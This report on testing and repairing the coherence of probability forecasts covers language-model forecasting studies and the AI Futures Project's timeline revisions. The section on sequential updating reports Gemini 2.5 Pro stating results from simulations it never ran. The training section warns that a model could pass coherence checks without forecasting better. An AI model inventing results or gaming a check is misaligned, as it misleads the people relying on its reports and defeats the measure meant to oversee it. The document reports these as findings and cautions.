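A list of checks can miss conflicts that none of them covers. The linear programme that Andrews and Sarkar published in September 2026 tests everything the rules of probability imply about a set of answers. It first lists the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes the questions can distinguish. It then calculates a bettor's profit in each atom by adding up the following over all the events:

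stake × (1 if the event happens in that atom, otherwise 0, minus the stated probability)

A positive stake means the bettor buys tickets on the event, and a negative one means the bettor sells them. The programme finds the stakes that maximise the bettor's lowest profit, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This maximum is zero if and only if the answers are coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which a language model forecasts a stock's return on the next trading day, in standard deviations of its recent returns.

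| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 |

The first two events make up the third, but their probabilities add to 0.7833 and the third's is 0.8167. The bettor pays (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = 0.2611 for tickets on the first two and receives 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722 for selling a ticket on the third. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one of the tickets they bought and pays out 1/3 on the one they sold. Otherwise no ticket pays anything. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

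The guaranteed profit of 0.0111 also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 (about 1.1 percentage points) and lowering the third by the same amount removes the conflict, and any other repair changes at least one of them by more. Andrews and Sarkar prove that if a repair makes the largest change to any answer as small as possible, that change always equals the guaranteed profit.

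Because the bettor can ignore new events, adding a fourth event can't lower this figure while the first three answers stay the same. The repair leads to the same result, since any coherent set within a given distance of all four answers is also within that distance of the first three. An average over checks can fall, however, because adding nine checks that pass to one that fails would cut the average violation by 90% without removing the contradiction.

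The programme measures the worst conflict, not the number of conflicts, so if two groups of questions have no logical connection, their combined incoherence is the larger of their individual incoherence scores.

The method also becomes impractical for large sets because, like an unrestricted joint distribution, it needs an entry for every atom. A forecaster can instead run it on a few related nodes at a time. The incoherence it finds in a small group is a lower bound on the incoherence of the whole model, but conflicts that span several groups could go unnoticed.

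### Fifteen language models and 100 stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date. They gave a language model each stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without the stock's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events (2⁴ − 2, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one), and asked the model about each event in a separate session.

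GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 language models, with an average profit of 0.0021. It was more coherent than the newest models in the test, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. At least one of its 14 answers would typically have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

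Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by consistency and by accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This fits Paleka and colleagues' finding that consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. However, the training data of some language models may have included the outcomes, which makes those models' Brier scores less trustworthy.

Incoherence rose when the questions had more logical connections. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about joint outcomes for two stocks, such as both falling sharply on the same day, added 0.0024 to the profit that measures its incoherence. Part of that increase could come simply from asking more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions in which the joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events with sets of eight in which they didn't. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the connected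 sets. With two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021. A risk model also gains logical connections as it gains nodes.

GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions were systematic. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, so averaging the repetitions helped only a little. The wording of the prompt had a stronger effect. Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise incoherence about tenfold. The most harmful were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a statement of optimism about the stock, but even "I had coffee this morning" had a measurable effect. Including a real news headline about the company also made the answers less coherent. Pasting an alarming article into the prompt for only one node could easily create this kind of conflict.

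Asking all 14 questions in one session reduced the incoherence almost to zero. This is consistent with the rule about adding events, because that rule applies to fixed answers and these answers changed.

The programme doesn't need outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about returns two, five and ten years ahead. The profits for these longer horizons were between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the profit for next-day returns. We can test estimates of AI risk by 2050 for coherence in the same way today.

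### Moving to the nearest coherent set

A forecaster who finds a conflict has to change at least one estimate. Hess and Levine describe a general approach of replacing the estimates with the nearest coherent set. A correction of this kind reduced the intelligence analysts' errors. The method can also merge several people's estimates into one coherent set, even if they estimated different events.

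The result depends on how one measures distance. If a forecaster's notes contain several estimates of the same event, the nearest single estimate is their ordinary mean when distance is measured by squared differences, and the geometric mean of their odds when it is measured by one version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Froolow's 1.6% and 9.65% differ because of the same choice between means.

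Predd and colleagues proved that each proper scoring rule has a matching distance to use for repairing incoherent forecasts. The nearest coherent set of probabilities by that distance scores better whatever happens, and the gain is at least as large as the distance. For the Brier score, the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the original and repaired probabilities. If an event is given 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, at a distance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The total squared error falls from 0.610 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.410 to 0.405 if it doesn't.

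The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so an individual forecast can get worse. If the event happens, the first forecast's move from 0.5 to 0.45 raises its squared error from 0.25 to 0.30. Paleka and colleagues corrected pairs and larger groups of forecasts but scored only the original question, so their disappointing result doesn't conflict with the theorem.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows how a repair can make a correct estimate wrong. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%. The nearest coherent pair of estimates is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both estimates. If they are 40% and 30%, the first estimate was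 exactly right and the repair makes it wrong. The total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second estimate improves by more than the first worsens.

The damage can spread further in a larger group. Suppose exactly one of five outcomes must happen, each with a true probability of 20%. A forecaster gives four of them 20% and the fifth 50%, so the total is 130%. Moving to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared differences, lowers each estimate by six percentage points. The wrong estimate falls to 44%, and the four correct ones fall to 14%. The total squared error drops from 0.090 to 0.072, but a forecaster who mainly needs one of those four probabilities now has a worse estimate.

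Hess and Levine suggest giving more weight to estimates that have more information behind them, which can limit the damage. If the 40% in the election example gets nine times the weight of the 50%, the repaired value is 41% instead of 45%. The probabilities alone don't show which estimate deserves more weight, so the forecaster has to look at the reasons for each one.

### Reading the reasons behind each forecast

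In a November 2026 paper, Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to make related forecasts more consistent. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, about alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and about a chain of increasingly broad events. Each group had about seven questions, including the original. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and gave a probability and written reasons for each question. A smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the forecasts and reasons in a group and revised each probability. Yuan and colleagues trained it with roughly equal weight on accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

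The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and the violations of rules about probabilities that should add up to 100%. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciliation | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
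| Trained on ten forecasts of one question, without related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the probabilities consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. Removing the reasons cut the improvement from 9.3% to 2.7%.

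Neither the consistency penalty nor the related questions made a detectable difference to accuracy. The differences between 9.3%, 9.7% and 8.9% could easily be due to chance, and even the lead over a simple average of ten forecasts isn't statistically significant. The experiment shows that a forecaster can become much more consistent without losing accuracy, but not that greater consistency caused the improvement.

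The method doesn't yet work for a whole risk model. Yuan and colleagues write that cost and running time prevent them from applying it to large numbers of related forecasts. Revising one forecast requires reading the reasons for every forecast in its group, so revising a whole group of seven means reading 49 sets of reasons, and a group of sixty would mean reading 3,600. Somebody also has to specify how the questions are related. The method covers only opposites, complete lists of alternatives and chains of implication, so it leaves out the conditional probabilities that connect the nodes of a risk model.

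A forecaster who has kept notes on each node can apply the main idea by hand. When two nodes conflict, the forecaster can reread the notes on both and change the node with the weaker support.

### Frontier models and the averaging rule

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the averaging check on seven language models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. One question is whether an invented textile plant will close. The prompt contains conflicting reports from three sources and records of how often two of them have been right before. The correct probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful is 25.8%. The plant's chance of closing is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless:

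0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%

A language model gave each of these probabilities in a separate session. Potash then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer its other probabilities implied.

The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, which give more weight to gaps near 0 and 1, the averages were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Most gaps were tiny when the task was a short calculation with every probability stated. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts and evidence given in words such as "usually", which is closer to what a forecaster of AI risk has to work with.

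Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Most of GLM's inconsistency varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it, while Gemini's largely persisted across wordings. Four of the seven language models had detectable persistent inconsistency, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. The errors mostly differed from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them. These estimates come from only 83 comparisons per language model and have wide margins of error.

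For every language model, questions with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62, so a large gap was a useful warning. The correlation exists partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. On questions with large gaps, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all questions, it was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the language model. People build risk models because they expect splitting a question into parts to give a better answer, but these results don't support that expectation for language models. However, each of Potash's questions came with a short and complete set of records, so answering directly was more feasible than it would be for a question like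 the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Updating on a series of observations

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether language models update correctly as evidence arrives. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the chance of each result, so Bayes' rule determined the correct answer after each experiment. The other task was a game of Twenty Questions about animals.

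Without written reasoning, the language models ended both tasks giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. With reasoning, they came close to the program's answer in the simpler version of the protein task. In Twenty Questions, the best of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

In a harder version of the protein task, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that the task needed a simulation, but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program's performance. Better language models were available by late 2026, but it probably still makes sense to have a language model help set up the network and ordinary software do the arithmetic.

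In the protein task, the language models were told how each result depended on the protein, and the results were treated as independent once the protein was known. Like the test of ACH with four tribes, the task therefore can't show whether the models would count a repeated news story twice.

### Answers and internal representations

A language model's stated probabilities may not reflect its internal activity. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated probabilities from the internal activity of 12 language models as they processed simple factual statements. These probabilities were close to coherent, but rarely exactly so. Making them coherent typically required an adjustment of between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

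Dies and colleagues also measured the stability of claims, meaning how often a claim kept enough support when the language model considered it together with other claims that it didn't reject. Among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 83% of the combinations of language model and subject. Two nodes at 60% could likewise move by very different amounts under the same challenge. The claims were about matters such as the locations of cities, so the results may not carry over to forecasts.

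### Training for coherence

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes but doesn't test a way to use the linear programme in training. A computer would generate events with known logical relationships, collect a language model's probabilities for them, and penalise the model in proportion to the bettor's guaranteed profit. The penalty can be calculated without knowing what happened, so training could include questions about the distant future. It could also include several wordings of the same question, and a second language model could search for questions that expose contradictions.

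Several studies that Andrews reviews suggest that training can help reduce inconsistency. Betz and Richardson made language models more coherent by training them on their own output. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues rewarded accurate forecasts during training and found fewer violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although they hadn't trained for consistency.

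Yuan and colleagues' results agree with Chandak's. Training removed about half of the violations even without a consistency penalty. Adding the penalty removed most of the rest and left accuracy about the same. So far, the evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

A language model trained only for coherence could also avoid any penalty by being certain of one arbitrary future. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better, and Andrews recommends the penalty only as a supplement to other training signals.

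## AI timelines forecasts revised in public: learning or drift

Consistency checks compare forecasts made at the same time, so they can't show whether a forecaster had good reason to change a number between versions of a model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has left an unusually full record of such changes. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a model of when this might happen. It has since revised its forecasts five times.

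Eli Lifland worked on every version. "Overall" means after his own adjustments for whatever the models leave out.

| Version | Event | Lifland's forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of August 2027 and December 2028 from two models, 2030 overall | |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 and March 2030 from the same models, revised | Corrected structure |
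| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 from a new model, mid-2032 overall | New structure |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 overall | New data |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 overall | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 | A report on faster progress at Anthropic |

The event being forecast changes twice. With a superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An automated coder is a less demanding milestone, reached when the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

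### Two models and their mistakes

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described both April models. The simpler one extends the trend in AI systems' time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon in March 2025 was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, just over 16 doublings away. At a steady 4.5 months each, those doublings would take 73 months.

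He also gave a 45% chance to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same doublings then take 37 months, and the horizon becomes infinite soon afterwards:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, today's abilities barely affect the answer. If the starting horizon had been one second instead of 15 minutes, the steady trend would have needed 44 more months, but the accelerating one only five more. (These figures ignore the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research.)

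The second model starts from the date when AI systems max out a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland trusted this model more than the first, but his overall median was later than either model's, partly because he expected the models to contain errors nobody had found.

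In May, Lifland made seven changes suggested or inspired by a reader, Peter Johnson, which moved the two models' medians later by 18 and 15 months. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of further software improvements to need more and more research. It added 13 months to the simpler model's median and 8 to the other's. Another change made accelerating growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which weakened the odd result about starting points.

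The effects Lifland listed for each change sum to 21 and 13 months instead of 18 and 15. He attributed the mismatch to noise, because each estimate came from only 5,000 simulations. Interactions between the changes could also contribute, as they did when Robins's rise was split into inputs and structure.

In June the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that the case for accelerating growth was conceptually flawed, that the models left out important variables, and that the more complicated model was the worse of the two. The blogger had written most of the critique before seeing the May version, but thought most of the objections still applied. By July Lifland had moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

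One error survived until December. The code was supposed to estimate how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. If the speed-up is 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end, the intended formula gives this value halfway:

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

The code omitted the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, so it calculated this instead:

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

By the authors' estimate, the bug changed the median by about nine months.

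Correcting the bug moved the date by nine months, though nothing had happened in the world to justify the change, so by a strict definition it was drift. But it would be unreasonable to leave a known error in place just to keep the forecast stable. Forecasters learn about their models as well as about AI, and it is useful to report the two separately.

### Five years later, mostly by remodelling

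The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both April models with one that simulates the whole process of automating AI research. The new model includes the computing power available for experiments and AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

To compare old and new, the authors ran the same event, a superhuman coder, through both. With every parameter at its median, the simpler April model gives January 2027 if growth accelerates and September 2028 if it is steady. The new model gives December 2031. They divided the larger gap, about five years, like this:

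| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year |

The clearest contribution from new data is 0.6 years within the second row, or 12% of the total, which came from time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than expected. The forecasters agree that remodelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

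The May and December comparisons both start from the April 2025 model, so adding May's 18 months to December's five years counts the correction for diminishing returns twice.

Lifland's overall median moved from 2030 to mid-2032, much less than the model's, because he had already allowed for unknown errors. But the first date is for a superhuman coder, and the second is for an automated coder, an easier milestone. In the new model, with his settings, an automated coder arrives in late 2030, about a year before a superhuman coder, so the two dates understate the delay by roughly a year.

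According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspaper articles compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. The two can differ a lot even within a single forecast, because a long tail of late dates makes the median later without moving the peak. Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence was 2027 when work on the AI 2027 scenario began and 2028 when it was published. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, so the actual shift since publication was nearly three years.

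### Shorter again in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time most of the reasons came from data. METR had improved its measurements, three new AI systems had continued the fast recent trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. The update doesn't give the number of months each reason contributed.

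Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast a little over six months earlier. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new data points, and it supported the shorter doubling time, so the same performance may have affected the forecast in three ways. Each can be defended, but an estimate of the required horizon should depend on what coding work requires, and an impressive result on METR's tasks is only indirect evidence about that.

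*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways of predicting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2 times and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, this would take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

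His three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and they all use the same model of computing power and research. Kokotajlo's five months was also based partly on Lifland's opinion, so the two men's forecasts are not fully independent either. Kokotajlo's overall median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030.

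The project also had a check that didn't depend on its models. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the original scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to 75%. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged, but the scenario can't drift because its text was fixed in April 2025.

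The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In August he had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By the November update, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

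In one of their methods, they left the model unchanged and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is ordinary conditioning, so the whole change in the forecast comes from the evidence and none from the model's structure.

The drawback of this approach is that it relies on the model in a region where the model had just predicted poorly. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and that the alternatives gave it 30%. The odds on the model fall from 9 to 9 × 0.04 / 0.30 = 1.2, so confidence in it drops to 55%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. They also reported its answer alongside simpler extrapolations, which ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

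Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research but not about the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. Someone who thinks that step needs slow data collection in other fields has no reason to change that view. In a risk model, the two steps have separate probabilities. If the chance of a superhuman researcher in time rises from 30% to 70%, and the chance of the next step given the first stays at 20%, the chance of both rises from 6% to 14%. It reaches 35% only if the model already put the next step at 50%.

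*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many other people's revised timelines from the same weeks, most of which were also responses to METR's report. A forecaster who has already updated on the report should give these timelines little further weight, except where they contain a new argument.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

The project's median forecast moved years later and then years earlier. Whether that is a bad sign depends on how a good forecaster's estimates should move.

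A credence is the probability someone gives to a statement at a particular time. For a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule, today's credence must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. The laboratory test from the start of this report shows why. Given that transformative AI arrives, the probability that the leading system is misaligned was 30%. Suppose the test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the system is misaligned and 30% of the time if it isn't. Then the overall chance of an alarming result is 39%.

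- After an alarming result, the credence rises to 0.18 / 0.39 = 46.2%.
- After a reassuring one, it falls to 0.12 / 0.61 = 19.7%.

0.39 × 46.2% + 0.61 × 19.7% = 30%

A forecaster's current probability should equal the weighted average of the probabilities conditional on each possible test result. Someone who expects their estimate to average 40% after seeing the evidence already has reason to say 40%.

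The rule requires the average of the possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, to equal the current forecast, but it allows a revision in one direction to be more likely than in the other. A forecaster at 10% might expect a 95% chance of falling to 7.9% and a 5% chance of rising to 50%. The average is still 10%, even though the next revision will almost certainly be downward. Predictable revision is a fault when the expected rises and falls don't cancel out.

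Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step argument appeared earlier, drew out a consequence in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*: nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling. To see why, call the current credence p and the chance of ever reaching 2p q. Imagine writing down the credence the first time it reaches 2p, or the final credence if it never does. The expected value of the number written down is still p. With probability q that number is at least 2p, and otherwise it is at least zero. So:

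p ≥ q × 2p, and therefore q ≤ 1/2

By the same argument, the chance of ever reaching k times the current credence is at most 1/k. At 2.76%, Robins could coherently have given at most a 16% chance to ever reaching 17.42% for the same event. Carlsmith's own estimate rose from about 5% to over 10% within roughly a year. A forecaster who makes no mistakes can still see an estimate double up to half the time, so one doubling doesn't prove a mistake.

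Carlsmith thinks people, including himself, often break the rule on AI risk because their gut feelings lag behind the arguments. Someone can accept the argument that very capable AI is coming and still find the idea unreal. Then a capable system appears, the danger feels vivid, and the person becomes more worried, even though they had predicted just such a system. He suggests imagining now what it will be like to see such systems up close, and worrying accordingly today. It still makes sense to update when a system arrives earlier or behaves worse than expected, because that is new evidence.

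Kokotajlo came close to announcing a predictable update in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his own when he revised them in one to three months. He left his median unchanged in the meantime. If he also expected his probability of, for example, an automated coder by 2029 to rise on average, he should have raised it immediately.

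Some of the drift in Lifland's forecasts was more ordinary. In mid-2024, his median forecast for the arrival of general intelligence moved from 2038 to 2035. He later couldn't remember why, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. A change log would have recorded any reason he had at the time.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns the rule about expected credence into a statistical test. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement in a credence equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

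The proof takes two lines. Let p be today's credence and r tomorrow's, so that the expected value of r is p:

expected movement = E[(r − p)²] = E[r²] − 2p × p + p² = E[r²] − p²

expected reduction = p − p² − E[r − r²] = E[r²] − p²

The same equality holds for each later step, so it holds for the whole path. Evidence that moves a forecaster a long way should therefore, on average, also bring the forecaster closer to certainty.

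Take a credence that goes 20%, 50%, 30%, 60%.

movement = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22

change in uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.16 = +0.08

This forecaster has changed their estimates a lot and is now less certain than at the start. Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.30, which looks like overreaction to each piece of news.

Movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average, so even a perfect forecaster will have individual paths that violate the equality. In the laboratory example, an alarming result produces movement of 0.026 but raises uncertainty by 0.039, while a reassuring result produces movement of 0.011 and lowers uncertainty by 0.052. Weighted by the probability of each result, movement and the reduction in uncertainty both average 0.017. Someone who saw only the alarming case would wrongly suspect an overreaction.

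Over many questions the luck averages out, and the test can expose double counting. Suppose a forecaster counts every such test result twice, once from the paper and once from the news story. An alarming result raises the credence from 30% to 63%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 12%. If the forecaster follows each question until the truth is known, uncertainty always falls from 0.21 to zero, so movement should average 0.21, but this forecaster's averages 0.27.

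That gap of 0.06 can't be detected on one question, because a perfect forecaster's movement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Across 100 independent questions, the standard error of the average falls to 0.02, a third of the gap. AI forecasts are harder to test this way because one report can move dozens of them on the same day. A hundred questions that all jumped after METR's estimate might provide little more information than one. Average movement below the reduction in uncertainty would suggest the opposite problem, that the forecaster reacts too little.

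In December 2025, a reader asked whether another year of data should make the AI Futures Project less uncertain about the date. An author for the project replied that in expectation it should, or else they were doing something wrong, but that uncertainty could easily rise, especially if progress looked slow and the possible dates spread further into the future. That answer is broadly right, but it concerns the width of a range of dates, which Augenblick and Rabin's equality doesn't cover.

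### Medians and moving milestones

Their test and Carlsmith's limit apply to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. A median date obeys neither. Suppose there is a 55% chance that some milestone arrives in 2030 and a 45% chance that it arrives in 2050, and that next year the forecaster will learn which. The median today is 2030. The expected value of next year's median is:

0.55 × 2030 + 0.45 × 2050 = 2039

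The forecaster can rationally expect next year's median date to be nine years later than today's, even though the probability of arrival by 2035 is 55% today and is expected to be 55% next year. Lifland's median fell at five revisions in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. This suggests that he may have been reacting too slowly, but it doesn't establish it, because a rational forecaster's median can also move in a predictable direction.

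The public record contains fewer probabilities for fixed dates. In 2021, Lifland gave a probability of more than 10% by 2036. He gave about 20% in July 2022, and his 2024 median of 2035 implies slightly over 50%. Someone whose estimate is 10% should see at most a 20% chance of it ever reaching 50%, so this rise is fairly surprising. But the early figures were for transformative AI and the later one was for general intelligence, so part of the rise could come from the change in what he was forecasting.

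The December 2025 post contains a better pair of forecasts. The simpler April model gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by its median date, August 2027. The new model gave 9% for the same event and date. Movement is 0.41² = 0.168, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.082. This match isn't evidence of good updating, because a single step from exactly 50% always gives equal values. A useful test would also need the later steps, and the November 2026 post doesn't include that event among its headline forecasts.

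Changing the event that a headline forecast refers to can create apparent movement or hide a real update. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then. If the forecaster switches the headline from the researcher to the coder next quarter, with no news, the published figure rises by 15 points. This adds 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to the measured movement, though neither forecast changed. If the headline instead switches from the coder to the researcher in the same quarter that evidence raises the researcher forecast to 40%, the published figure stays at 40% and doesn't show the update.

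The conditions a forecast assumes matter just as much. Since August 2026 the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors hadn't made one. If a forecaster gives an automated coder by 2028 a 50% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, the unconditional probability is 40%, so dropping the allowance raises the forecast by ten percentage points.

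The project had sensible reasons to change milestones, since an event that seemed the natural focus in 2025 may matter less once AI is doing much of the research. It also keeps dated forecasts for several milestones on its website, so its November post could include Kokotajlo's August probability for a superhuman AI researcher. A forecaster who changes the headline event can keep a smaller record of this kind by estimating the old event once more on the day of the switch and continuing to update a few old questions, with their original wording and dates, until they resolve.

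## Adding one node to a small model, step by step

The AI Futures Project rebuilt whole models between forecasts, but most changes to a personal risk model are smaller. For example, a forecaster reads about competition between AI developers, decides that it matters, and adds a node for it. Even one new node can contradict two old estimates and make it easy to count the same news twice.

This example extends the three-node model from the start of this report. Transformative AI (A) arrives by 2040 with probability 0.6. Given A, the leading system is misaligned (M) with probability 0.3. Catastrophe (C) has a probability of 0.2 given M and 0.01 given A without M, so the headline probability is 4.02%. The new node, R, is an intense race between developers, with a probability of 0.5 given A. These numbers are invented too.

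### Defining the race and looking for overlap

"Intense race" is too vague for a node, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether there was one. *Clarity Test*, a Stanford University teaching slide, requires a node's value to be "knowable in principle". Of the slide's examples, the price of gasoline in cents per gallon passes easily, but a user's personality, described as either dominant or submissive, fails unless somebody adds a way to tell the two apart.

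Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes building a network of about 30 nodes with a plant pathologist, to diagnose root damage in apple trees. They defined "temporary damage" as a 25% loss of fruit this year, and "permanent damage" as a 60% loss this year and 15% in every later year. Here is a definition of R in the same spirit:

*By the end of 2028, at least two of the five developers with the most computing power have released an AI system before finishing safety tests that they had publicly promised to finish first.*

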